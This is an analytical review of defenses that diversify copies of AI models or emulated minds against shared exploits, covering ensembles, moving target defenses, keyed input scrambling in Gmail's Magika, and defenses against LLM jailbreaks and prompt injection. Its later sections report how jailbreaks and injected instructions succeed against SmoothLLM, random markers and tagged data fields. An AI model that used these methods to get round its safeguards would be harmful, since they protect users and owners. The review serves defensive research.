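An owner with a set of variants can pick one at random for each query, let several vote on each answer, or give each copy one variant permanently. The last option most closely resembles a population of minds, since each mind would keep its own parameters and mostly act alone.

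The networks in *What's in the box?!* are meant for fixed use. A set of eight classified 93.5% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary network. On images doctored to fool one of the eight, the other seven were right 89.9% of the time. Adversarial training, a common way to harden a network, trains it on doctored images with the correct labels. By comparison, three networks separately trained this way were right only 59.0% of the time on images made to fool one another.

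The network that the attacker studied had no protection, and the other seven erred on 10.1% of the attacked images. Across all eight networks, the attack caused errors 21.3% of the time, which matches the formula for how far one exploit reaches (1/8 + 7/8 × 0.101). Attacks that aimed for a wider margin did more damage. The other seven networks were right on 79.1% of those images, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points between pairs, so some pairs still shared many vulnerabilities. Going from seven networks to eight slightly raised the overall error rate under the wider-margin attack, from 28.9% to 30.8%.

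In the most encouraging test, the attacker tuned images to fool three of four networks at once. The fourth was still 96.9% accurate on those images, so practicing on more variants didn't help against an unseen one. When the attacker tuned images on all four, every network's accuracy fell to 0.1% or less.

With so few variants, an attacker could collect them all. If eight variants are equally common, someone who steals copies at random needs about 22 on average to get one of each. Making many more variants is difficult because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 28 for eight variants to 499,500 for a thousand. Penalizing every pair among five networks at once lowered accuracy on clean photographs to 91.3%. Comparing only three randomly chosen networks at each step raised it to 93.7%. Training a fifth network against four finished ones was quicker but gave only 90.5%, a drawback for an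 owner who wants to add variants later.

### Picking a network at random

A service that picks a network for each query has to decide how often to use each one. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, treat this as a game in which the defender commits to the odds first. The attacker watches until the odds are clear, then chooses the most damaging attack. If a share α of users are attackers, the defender picks the odds that maximize

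α × (accuracy under the attacker's best attack) + (1 − α) × (accuracy for honest users)

One experiment used three networks of different designs that read handwritten digits. When every user was an attacker, even the best single network got 88.4% of the digits wrong. Picking one of the three at random, with equal odds, cut this to 76%. The best odds, 27.4%, 6.1% and 66.5%, cut it to roughly 70%. At those odds the three available attacks work about equally well, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them.

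The improvement was small because the attacks transferred so well. Images made to fool the second network also fooled the third 76% of the time. Sengupta and colleagues summarize this with a score called differential immunity. For each attack, they take the highest and lowest percentages of images on which it fools any of the networks, and calculate

(highest − lowest + 1)/(highest + 1)

The set's score is the lowest value for any attack, so it is close to 1 only if every attack that breaks one network leaves another almost unaffected. The digit networks scored 0.29, and six well-known photograph classifiers scored 0.34. When each photograph classifier was chosen with the best odds, the set was right on 42% of doctored images, compared with about 22% for the best single network. Sengupta and colleagues warn that choosing networks with equal odds can be worse than always using the strongest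 one, because the weak networks are then used just as often.

In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) re-examined random choice with an attacker who could see the gradient of whichever network answered. The attacker adjusted a photograph one step at a time, for up to 20 steps. On average, the attacker needed 2.2 to 2.4 steps to fool a single ordinary network and 4.6 to fool a random choice among three ordinary networks of different designs. Hardening helped more. A single hardened network lasted 8.1 to 8.5 steps on average, and three lasted 9.7. A hardened network paired with an ordinary one of the same design lasted only 5.5 to 5.8 steps, because the ordinary one usually failed first.

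Ahmed and colleagues blame the shared vulnerability on similar gradients. When they compared two designs, the average cosine similarity between gradients was between 0.84 and 0.96, whereas for unrelated directions in an image this size it would be close to zero. Each figure comes from a single image, so the exact values mean little. They suggest training the networks to have different gradients, which they had not yet tried. Given the 21% result for the cosine penalty, such training probably would not be enough by itself.

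In *Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI*, Martin, Fan and colleagues (2021) similarly found that combining a varied set of networks with random changes to the inputs and outputs was ineffective against an attacker who knew the models. Their networks were too alike, but an attacker with full knowledge also defeated the four networks that had been trained to fail differently, so more variety might not have made this defense work.

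### Letting several networks vote

Song and colleagues designed an embedded-vision system for cars that uses voting. The car's computer retrains 20 noisy versions of the factory network, which takes 11 to 18 passes through the data, compared with 22 to 44 for training from scratch. Making all 20 networks for traffic signs took about 45 minutes. The car could do this while charging overnight, with each new network replacing the oldest.

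The networks vote on each image. The majority's answer is used, and any disagreement raises an alarm. With three networks, the alarm caught about half of all attacks, and with 20 it caught more than 90%. With enough noise, the vote gave the right answer on 98% of doctored photographs and traffic signs. But the strictest alarm went off for more than a fifth of clean photographs. For traffic signs, a looser threshold gave false alarms on only 4% of clean images. If a person classified the disputed signs, almost every attack failed.

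These attackers knew only the factory network and made the smallest changes that would fool it. Networks trained from scratch resisted even better because they had less in common with the factory network. Song and colleagues reported transfer rates of 7% to 17% for newly trained networks of the same design, so the rates for retrained networks may be higher.

In *HybridMTD* (2025), Tahayori, Saad and colleagues compared voting with random choice. They trained ten networks for each task and had four, chosen at random, vote on each input. The attacker knew all ten and prepared against four. In one attack on handwritten digits, accuracy was 0.3% for a single network, 74.6% with random choice, and 94.9% with voting.

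Voting helped much less with text. The networks labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and under a one-step attack the three approaches scored 19.7%, 21.4% and 22.2%, all worse than guessing. Attacks prepared against a few text networks tended to work on most of the pool. Voting did help when four of the ten networks had learned from data with half the labels wrong, scoring 63.1% compared with 33.9% for random choice. These were small classifiers, and none of the experiments in this section used a large language model.

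### Replacing the whole pool

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, combine most of these ideas with an expiry date. Their system goes through a cycle:

1. Add random noise to a trained base network to make several variants, ten in the main tests.
2. Retrain each variant on its own altered version of the training images, for example with the images shifted or rotated. If a variant doesn't recover its accuracy, start it again with less noise.
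3. Harden some of the variants with adversarial training and leave the rest alone, since hardening lowers accuracy on clean images.
4. Run every variant on each query and return the most confident answer.
5. After a fixed number of queries, retire the whole pool and switch to one prepared in advance.

In the tests, each pool lasted 1,000 queries. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly. Five of the ten variants were hardened in the digit tests, and eight of ten in the photograph tests.

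| Images and attack | One ordinary network | One hardened network | Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 99.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| Digits, one-step attack | 10.0 | 42.4 | 71.4 |
| Digits, optimized attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.8 |
| Digits, repeated queries | 29.0 | 59.4 | 97.8 |
| Photographs, no attack | 83.6 | 75.4 | 84.6 |
| Photographs, one-step attack | 20.0 | 36.6 | 36.4 |
| Photographs, optimized attack | 1.3 | 1.3 | 44.5 |
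| Photographs, repeated queries | 39.0 | 59.1 | 60.9 |

Morphence kept its accuracy on clean images, but on photographs it was no better than a single hardened network against the one-step attack and only slightly better against repeated queries. Its best results were against the optimized attack, but they are the least convincing. The attacker built both the one-step and optimized attacks on the base network, so those results mostly measure how poorly the attacks transferred to the pool.

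Amich and Eshete also measured transfer between variants in pools of four unhardened variants. For photographs, 86% of successful one-step attacks and 78% of successful query attacks also worked on another variant. When the variants were trained without the altered images, these rates were 95% and 84%. Transfer was lowest when only some variants in a pool were hardened, which fits Littlewood and Miller's argument for making variants by different methods.

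*Morphence* tested replacement by repeating attacks that had worked on its first pool of models against four later pools. On images of digits, 87% of these attacks failed, but only 21% failed on photographs, where a new pool still had most of the old one's weaknesses. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) reports even worse results for malware classifiers. Files that had evaded Morphence, MTDeep or a voting system could evade the same defense again, with a repeat rate of 100%. A later version, *Morphence-2.0* (2022), adds a detector for inputs that don't resemble the training data.

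The time it takes to make a new pool also limits how often pools can be replaced. Suppose a pool takes time Tₙ to make, a query takes time T_q, and K pools are in reserve. For the reserve to last until the next pool is ready, each pool has to last more than Tₙ/(K·T_q) queries. If a pool takes an hour to make, a query takes a hundredth of a second and there are five pools in reserve, each pool has to last more than 72,000 queries. But at that rate the system uses pools faster than it makes them, so the reserve shrinks. In the long run, each pool would have to last about 360,000 queries, unless the owner made several pools at once.

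### Using these methods on minds

Of these results, the transfer rates between individual networks apply most directly to a population of minds. On small photographs, attacks transferred about 10% of the time between eight networks trained to fail differently, and 78% to 86% of the time between Morphence's unhardened variants. The attacks differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training networks to fail differently reduces transfer far more than adding noise and retraining does.

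An owner could also apply the odds in MTDeep across copies. Instead of using a variant for 66.5% of queries, the owner could give it to 66.5% of the copies, and the expected share that falls to the attacker's best exploit would be the same. The voting results apply only where several copies decide together, as they might before an irreversible action, because a copy working alone has no others to outvote its mistake and no more confident copy to defer to.

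Finding a penalty to train with is harder. An image's gradient shows which small changes are dangerous, but nobody has a comparable measure for persuasive arguments. An owner could collect known frauds and penalize pairs of variants that fall for the same ones. This might also separate some weaknesses outside the collection, since the eight image networks were right on more than 90% of images from two kinds of attack that their training hadn't covered. But training could avoid the penalty by giving each copy a different weakness.

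Resetting a copy to its saved state, as in Shulman's scheme, undoes an exploit that has already worked but leaves the copy just as vulnerable to the next attempt. Replacing the copy with a new variant might remove the vulnerability, though the photograph results suggest that it usually wouldn't. *What's in the box?!* mentions the option of holding some variants back and releasing them when attackers start to break the current ones often. This may suit minds better than a fixed schedule, since each replacement loses whatever the old copy learned on the job. If the new copy catches up by reading its predecessor's notes, it may also pick up a bad argument that the predecessor accepted.

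## Whether separate experience makes copies different

Copies would also diverge on their own, since each has its own conversations and work. If they diverged enough, an owner could avoid the expense of adding noise, retraining them or planning different schooling for each. But a mind's deepest weaknesses are probably not in the parts that change fastest.

### Context, memory and disposition

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one emulated payroll clerk. Two copies can differ in their present context (what they are dealing with right now), their stored memories, or their dispositions, which are lasting habits of feeling and judgment encoded in an emulation's synapses or a network's parameters.

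A fraud could depend on any of these. A false invoice might get through only because the clerk is tired and has just approved two like it, and the same invoice would fail with a copy that has just started its day. A caller who poses as a supplier the clerk met last spring relies on the clerk's memory, and a copy that has since heard that the supplier went out of business will hang up. Another caller cries, because this clerk can't bear to turn away someone in distress. That probably works on all thousand copies, since the clerk had this trait long before the scan.

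Memory and disposition are easier to separate in today's AI systems than in emulations. Instances of one version share their weights, which stay fixed until somebody trains the system again, and differ only in the text they process. In some products that text includes saved notes from earlier conversations, so an AI system's memory is mostly extra context. In an emulation, learning a name and becoming more suspicious would both change synapses, so there would be no clear line between the two, and both could shift over the years.

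### How far a conversation changes an AI system

Context alone can change a model's behavior a lot. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. In some tests, two models from different companies discussed moral dilemmas, or requests that one of them would answer and the other would refuse. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did research on the web, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed.

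| Model | Debate | Persuasion (range over five techniques) | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 60.8–72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 15.1–29.3 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 22.8–24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8–42.2 | 12.2 | 10.1 |

The models' actions also changed, including which tool they chose for a task. In long conversations, actions kept shifting after stated opinions had settled. All these models are from 2025. The researchers picked requests on which models already disagreed, so the rates for ordinary questions may be lower.

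So two copies that have read different books may well give different answers. But the table also suggests that openness to persuasion comes mainly from the weights. Changing the technique, say from evidence to empathy, moved GPT-5's figure by at most 12 points, while replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 lowered it by at least 36 points for every technique. Copies share their weights, so a copy of GPT-5 with an unusual past is probably about as easy to persuade as any other. Geng and colleagues didn't test this directly by giving copies different histories and then trying the same argument on each.

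Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, studied where a language model stores the difference between two conversations. As a model processes each token, it saves lists of numbers that it uses to process later tokens. The researchers took a conversation that had gradually led an open model, Qwen 3 32B, to describe itself as a conscious being, and slightly altered the saved numbers for the model's own earlier replies without changing the transcript. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered version always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered version always called itself a language model. On 12 other questions, the alteration lowered the model's score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (ordinary assistant) to 9 (conscious being). The weights were the same throughout, and a new conversation would start without any of these saved numbers.

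They also suggest that models tend to settle into a small number of stable characters. They see partial evidence for three: the helpful assistant, an "evil" character and the supposedly conscious one. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and models fine-tuned on extreme sports seem to develop the same "evil" character. If this is right, a million separate conversations might produce only a few kinds of copy.

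Some of those kinds are easier to exploit. According to research that Beckmann and Butlin review, a model that plays a villain at a user's request still refuses harmful requests, but one that has become deeply absorbed in the character does not, and is hard to bring out of it.

### How many targets there are

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability, asks whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen. It proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires to decide. It also notes that people can copy an agent's weights alone, its weights and instructions, or its whole conversation so far.

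Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversational memory. Beckmann and Butlin think there are three serious candidates for the mind: the model as it runs in one conversation, the part of a conversation in which one character is active, and whatever produces that character in all the model's conversations. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes six coherent ways to draw the boundary, including the weights, the instance, the collective and the character.

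For an attacker, the number of targets depends on the exploit. The seventeen instances are one target if the fault is in the weights, but seventeen if the exploit needs something that only one conversation contains. If the exploit works only on a certain character, the attacker has to find the instances that are in that character or can be led into it. This count doesn't settle the moral question of whether copies that have diverged are separate persons.

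### Short-lived copies and clans

Emulations could change more deeply than AI systems with fixed weights, but Hanson expects most of them not to live long enough to do so. In *The Age of Em*, "spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire when it is over, and many of their tasks take about an hour. Hanson forecasts that most emulations will have a subjective age of 50 or more. Two spurs copied from the same 50-year-old worker in the morning would still share about 99.997% of their lives after a 12-hour workday.

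Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, though the worker loses the chance to learn from the task. An owner who kept copies running for years just to make them different would give up that saving. Hanson also expects employers to want trainees whose productivity varies a lot, so they can pick the best, but workers whose productivity varies little.

Copies that live longer would have more room to diverge. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, and each newly copied team to develop its own culture quickly. Hanson says it is unclear whether a copy's sense of shared identity would fade gradually or all at once as the copies diverged. Clans of copies could still coach their members using statistics about how similar copies' lives had gone, but this would help only if the copies reacted much alike. A fraudster with the same statistics could exploit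 that similarity. Team cultures would make the coaching less useful, and presumably the fraudster's predictions too.

Copies of older people would also diverge more slowly. If older minds are less flexible, ten years of work would probably change a copy of a fifty-year-old less than ten years of childhood change a child.

### Drift from neural noise

Corry Shores argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that an emulation would drift away from its original even if the scan were perfect. Shores describes the brain's random fluctuations as "wild", meaning that extreme events are much more common than a bell curve predicts. An emulation would have to reproduce that randomness, and its mind could then diverge from the original's. The same argument would apply to two copies of one emulation.

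A commenter replying to *Misbehaving Machines* on a forum argues that a perfect emulation given the same inputs will produce the same outputs, and that an emulation can diverge greatly from its original without noise. For example, a man might decide before the scan that he will afterward recall a digit he has memorized, then adopt a religion if it is 1 or become an atheist if it is 0. If the scan gets the digit wrong, the man and his emulation will soon lead very different lives. Another commenter adds that noise alone would make an emulation differ from its original no more than a person differs from their recent self.

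That last comparison seems about right for security. If an owner gave each copy its own random numbers, the copies would act differently even in identical rooms, but their temperaments would stay roughly the same. A clerk who gives in to a crying caller on Monday would probably do so again on Thursday. The digit example shows that a small difference can have large effects, but people rarely let so much depend on one digit.

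### Animals with the same genes

Biologists have measured how genetically identical animals become different. *New neurons stand out from the crowd*, an annotated reprint from Science in the Classroom, describes a 2013 experiment in which Freund and colleagues put 40 inbred female mice, four weeks old, into one large enclosure for three months. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded its movements. The researchers scored how widely and evenly each mouse used the enclosure.

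The variance between the mice's scores grew 22-fold between the first quarter of the experiment and the last. But the score was cumulative, so even if every mouse had kept its first habits, each difference would have become four times as large and the variance 16 times. A mouse's early score did not significantly predict how fast its total then grew, which is better evidence of real change. Mice that roamed more widely also tended to have more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory (correlation 0.46).

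*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* reports a similar experiment with 38 mice, in which each three-week block was scored separately. Here too, the differences between mice grew. Fifteen mice kept roaming roughly as widely as before, and another fifteen roamed less over time. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes that small initial differences grow through a feedback loop in which behavior changes the brain and the changed brain leads to more of the same behavior.

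Experiments on the Amazon molly can separate the effects of experience from differences present at birth. This fish gives birth to clones of itself and doesn't care for its young, so researchers can raise each one alone from its first day. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017), Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf isolated some fish at birth and left others with their siblings for 7 or 28 days. They tested 94 fish four times each at seven weeks old. Among the fish that had always lived alone, differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in distance swum, and the rest was variation between tests of the same fish. Time with siblings made no clear difference.

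In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 fish every three seconds of the day for ten weeks. Differences between individuals accounted for 65% of the variation in swimming speed on the first day of life. Those early differences predicted behavior ten weeks later and widened over that time.

*Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026) followed 107 fish from 13 mothers for four weeks, with about half the fish in water that carried a predator's scent. The mother's identity explained 66% of the variation in swimming speed, while other differences between individuals explained only 6%. For time spent near a shelter, the mother's identity explained 2% and other individual differences 27%. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother on speed, but they had only eight mothers.

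The predator's scent made the fish slower and kept them closer to shelter on average, but it didn't change how much they differed from one another. So a population whose members have different habits can still shift its overall behavior in response to a shared signal. An exploit might well shift the behavior of copies with different personalities in the same way.

These animals share genes, whereas copies would start with the same developed mind. Much of the fish's individuality was present at birth, but copies of an adult would all inherit the results of the same accidents in the womb, so the fish results probably overstate how different copies would become. The mice are a closer comparison because their differences grew after birth, though they were young and had most of their experience ahead of them. None of these experiments tested whether a trick that worked on one animal also worked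 on another.

### Identical twins

Identical twins also show how much people with the same genes can differ. Plomin (2024), in *Nonshared environment*, reports that at least half the variation in mental health problems comes from measurement error and influences that children in the same family don't share. Thirty years of research has found that specific events and differences in parenting explain only 1–2% of the variation. Plomin suspects that much of the rest is random noise in biological development. In *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health*, the correlation between identical twins at age 12 ranged from 0.28 for symptoms of depression to 0.69 for conduct disorder.

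Other studies measured traits closer to susceptibility. Vellani, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the heritability of belief formation*, asked 528 twins to estimate their own risk of 40 misfortunes, such as card fraud. The twins then saw the average risk for similar people and later estimated their own risk again. The amount they moved toward the average correlated at 0.32 between identical twins and 0.10 between fraternal twins. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, studied 1,012 twins and relatives. Genes accounted for about 5% of the differences in how much people trusted others, which was not significantly different from zero.

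Separate experience looks promising as a way to make copied minds differ, because experience seems to matter a great deal for trust and for how people respond to new information. But identical twins may be a poor guide to how much copies would differ, since twins have had separate brains since before birth, while two copies would share decades of memories.

A low correlation between twins is also little help in predicting whether one fraud would fool both. It measures how much more alike twins are than strangers, and strangers share many weaknesses. If a fraud works on 90% of people, it will fool both twins at least 80% of the time, even if their levels of trust are unrelated.

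### What makes copies alike again

Copies stay different only if their owner lets them. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a snapshot every five subjective minutes. If an owner restores all copies from one snapshot each morning, much as in Shulman's scheme, no copy has more than a day of its own experience. *The Artificial Self* points out that restoring an earlier state also helps an opponent. An AI system that objects during a negotiation reveals something about itself, and if somebody rolls the conversation back, the opponent can use that information against a version that doesn't remember the encounter.

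Pooling memories has a subtler effect. As a made-up illustration, suppose each day's separate experience adds an amount d to the variance between copies. Every night, the copies exchange memories, and each moves a fraction f of the way toward the group's average. The variance at the end of a day then levels off at

V = d/(1 − (1 − f)²)

If f is a tenth, V is about 5.3d, however long the copies live. Without pooling, V would be 1,000d after a thousand days, about 190 times as much. So even light pooling could keep copies nearly the same. Pooling could also spread a false memory that an attacker planted in one of them.

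Copies still need to share some memories to warn one another, so an owner might do best to share memories of known frauds and keep the rest separate.

Updates applied to every copy change how all of them are disposed to behave. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical agent that starts as "Claude 6.1" and later receives new weights, instructions and conversations. When a company replaces the weights behind all its instances, they can keep their separate notes but will all have the new model's weaknesses. Something similar might happen to emulations if their owners applied the same useful tweak to every copy.

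### Which weaknesses would fade

Differences in context would stop some exploits. If a fraudster sent the tired clerk's invoice to a thousand copies at once, some would be rested enough to catch it. But the fraudster could send it again later, or write a longer message that put the copies in the mood the exploit needs. Differences in context therefore protect best against an attacker who gets only one attempt.

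Separate memories look more useful, particularly against impersonation. Two copies can each agree on a password with their own manager, and neither will know the other's. A thief who stole a copy last year could practice attacks on it as often as they liked, but the stolen copy wouldn't know what the current copies have learned since. This only works if the copies keep their own memories, so they can't be restored to an earlier state every morning.

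The clerk's weakness for crying callers would be much harder to remove this way. In an AI system with fixed weights, experience can only add notes and instructions that counter the weakness, and it returns whenever they are missing. In an emulation, years of separate life might reduce it in some copies, especially any that remembered losing money to such a caller. But copies in the same job might also pick up the same new bad habits. An owner could test the effect of separation by keeping some copies apart for a day, some for a year and some for ten years, then trying the same frauds on each group. Until someone has such results, it would be unwise to rely on experience to remove flaws the copies inherited from their template.

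## Varying only what an attacker can reach

An owner could also give each copy its own secret setting for how it receives pictures, text or instructions, without changing the copy itself. An exploit tuned to one copy's setting might then arrive garbled at another. This approach varies only what security engineers call the attack surface, the parts of a system that an outsider's input can reach. A version of it now helps protect Gmail from malicious attachments. The approach probably does much less against a persuasive argument, since any setting that lets a copy understand its mail also lets it understand the argument.

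### The Gmail file classifier

Gmail's most thorough malware scanners are too slow to run on every attachment, and each specializes in certain file types. After a quick check for known malware, a neural network called Magika helps identify the file's type from 1,536 of its bytes (512 each from the start, middle and end). Gmail then sends the file to the matching scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

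Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran it with the same parameters, so anyone could practice on an exact copy. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested how much this helped an attacker. They used 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognized. Attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded against the known model 90% of the time. When the files also had to keep working, 13 bytes were enough for 90% success on seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through the whole system to a second account of their own, though they had to remove its file extension first.

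They then compared ways of making Gmail's private network differ from the published one. The attacker in these tests knew the method but not its secrets, and could train substitute networks on similar files.

Retraining the network from a different random start cut the success rate for ten-byte changes from 90% to 35%. But the attacker could train several substitutes and look for changes that fooled all of them. Even one extra substitute made the attacks noticeably more effective, and with many substitutes they were almost as effective as attacks on the known model.

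Giving the private network a different architecture, such as more layers, made attacks developed on a single substitute even harder. An attacker who trained substitutes with many architectures could again regain much of the lost effectiveness, though success wasn't guaranteed.

The private network could also read different bytes, for example by starting a few hundred bytes further into the file. This hidden preprocessing is the simplest way to vary only the input, and it worked well against a single substitute. But attackers with up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading from randomly chosen positions, succeeded more than 90% of the time. They needed less computing power if they first sent test files to Gmail's network and used its answers to work out which bytes it was reading.

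Having many possible settings did not keep the network safe. If each of the three segments can shift by up to 200 bytes either way, the settings number about 64 million. A few thousand substitutes were still enough to attack it successfully, presumably because networks that read nearly the same bytes have nearly the same weaknesses.

Training the private network on doctored files protected it only until the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it covered ten-byte changes, and to below 90% when it covered fifteen.

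Nasr and colleagues also tried gradient separation, which is similar to the penalty on shared gradients in networks trained to fail differently. They fine-tuned the public network so that the changes that hurt it most no longer hurt the private network most. This barely affected accuracy and weakened attacks from one substitute, but attackers did much better when they used the same method to train more substitutes.

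### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defense that held up best borrows from AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. In a typical round, AES replaces each byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with a secret key. Changing one byte of a block alters four bytes after one such round and all 16 after two. The full cipher has at least ten rounds, which would leave a network almost no patterns to learn from.

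Nasr and colleagues scrambled each file's 96 blocks with a single keyed round and trained the private network on the result. Matching blocks still match after being scrambled with the same key, so the network can still learn what the start of a PDF looks like. A network trained with another key has to learn different patterns.

The attacker had 512 substitute networks, trained with different keys and random starts, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. These changes rarely fooled the private network. Even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time, and some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes, because changing enough bytes at random also causes errors. This result is encouraging for a population of copies with separate keys, since practice on hundreds of networks gave the attacker little help against the next one.

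One round of AES reduced accuracy only slightly and took less than a microsecond per file. More rounds significantly reduced accuracy, as did a stricter form of AES that links each block to the previous one. Google has deployed the one-round version in Gmail.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the defense has limits. An attacker who obtains the private network and its key can still fool it, and one who can send it enough test files may not need either. Attacks built on entirely unrelated networks might also fool it. File types also differ so clearly that a network can tell them apart after some scrambling, but scrambling may hurt accuracy on harder tasks.

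Gmail's network works on scrambled files because it learned from them, but an existing mind would be unable to read scrambled text. If software unscrambled the text first, the mind would see the original, including any exploit. The owner would therefore have to train the mind separately for each key, which would change it. An emulation might learn to cope with a mild distortion, as people do after some days in glasses that turn everything upside down, but this learning would also change the emulated brain.

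Secret keys were already a familiar defense for image classifiers. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) argued that randomness without a secret is weak because attackers can bypass or account for it. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambled small blocks of each image and considered attackers who train a substitute model with their own key. According to *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024), shuffling pixels with different keys can make attacks less likely to transfer, even between networks with the same architecture.

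In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) built the key into the network instead. They imagined a firm that uses the same network in home security cameras and in bank vaults, so a thief could buy a home camera and practice on it. In their design, each network is trained to avoid certain patterns of internal activity, determined by its key, and an alarm goes off if one appears later.

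In one test on small photographs, a strong attack built on one network cut another network's accuracy to 21%, but the alarm caught 95.5% of the doctored images. An attack that made smaller changes cut accuracy only to 61%, but it set off the alarm just 0.3% of the time. Shumailov and colleagues also report that they could usually trace a detected attack to the device used to develop it. An owner of copied minds could use this to find out which copy had been stolen.

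### Changing text at random

An owner can alter the text sent to a language model without retraining it. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used this against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its safety rules. Some jailbreaks rely on a string of characters, found by computer search, that looks like nonsense to a person. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in these strings could cut their success rate to below 1%.

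SmoothLLM makes several copies of each message, changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks which answers break the rules and returns an answer from the majority. Let α be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. With N copies, the defense succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defense works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.3, it works 15% of the time, less often than a single altered copy would. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps attacks that survive most of the changes.

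Attacks written in fluent language can survive these changes, because a few wrong letters rarely alter what a sentence means. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 such attacks on six open models in *Breaking the Assumptions*. On average, 13.3% of the attacks succeeded without SmoothLLM and 15.2% succeeded with it. Even with no defense, four of the models refused every attack, so the choice of model mattered far more than SmoothLLM.

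Changing more characters doesn't solve this. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) warns that heavy character noise often destroys a message's meaning, so the model stops being useful before the defense can guarantee much. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers SmoothLLM a looser guarantee that allows a small chance of an altered attack working, but it still applies only to attacks that usually fail once enough of their characters change.

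In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues changed the wording instead. Their defense makes several versions of a message, for instance by paraphrasing or summarizing it, and combines the model's answers. They designed it partly to stop attacks that work through meaning, although a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful. When Pratap and colleagues tested it, the average attack success rate was 16.0%, again slightly higher than with no defense. Nearly all the successes were on two models, so these small differences may not mean much, but there is no sign that rewording helped.

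### Secret markers and split words

Randomness can also help a model tell whose text it is reading. AI agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers, sometimes mistake an outsider's text for instructions from their owner. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, put the outsider's text between a pair of markers picked at random for each request, and told the model to ignore any instructions there. A longer list of pairs helps only up to a point, as does adding variants. If attacks with the wrong markers still work 5% of the time, an attacker who knows the whole list succeeds about 6% of the time against 100 pairs and 5% against a million.

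After the researchers selected the best markers, attack success rates on four models ranged from 1.8% to 8.2%. Choosing and adding the markers took 0.06 milliseconds per request. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On GPT-3.5, attack success rates ranged from 21% to 95% across five versions, and using all five equally often would have given an average of about 47%. An owner who wanted to randomize instructions would therefore have to find several good versions first.

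Wang and colleagues tested the defense only on agents that summarize text, and they left attackers who adapt to it for future work. *AutoDojo* (2026), which searches for new attacks instead of reusing a fixed list, found that testing with fixed lists often greatly overstates how well defenses work. The rates for random markers may therefore be too favorable.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the secret in the labels of the agent's data. An agent may receive an email as a set of labeled fields, such as the sender and the body, and an outsider can try to make part of the body look like trusted data. The researchers added a random six-character tag to each label. There are about two billion possible tags if the characters are lowercase letters and digits.

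In JSON, a common format for such data, the tags cut the attacks' success rate from 31–43% to 0–3% on six models. The rate stayed that low even when the attacker had the right tag, so the tag's secrecy can't fully explain the drop. An added instruction to trust only tagged fields may have made the models more careful. On web pages, where the tags replaced the numbers that identify buttons, no attack worked without the right tag, but 60–100% of attacks worked with it.

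The tags helped less in complete agents, where the attack success rate fell from 49.1% to 28.7% and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item, such as a fake payment, to a list that the agent used in full. These attacks didn't depend on any particular label, so the tags didn't stop them.

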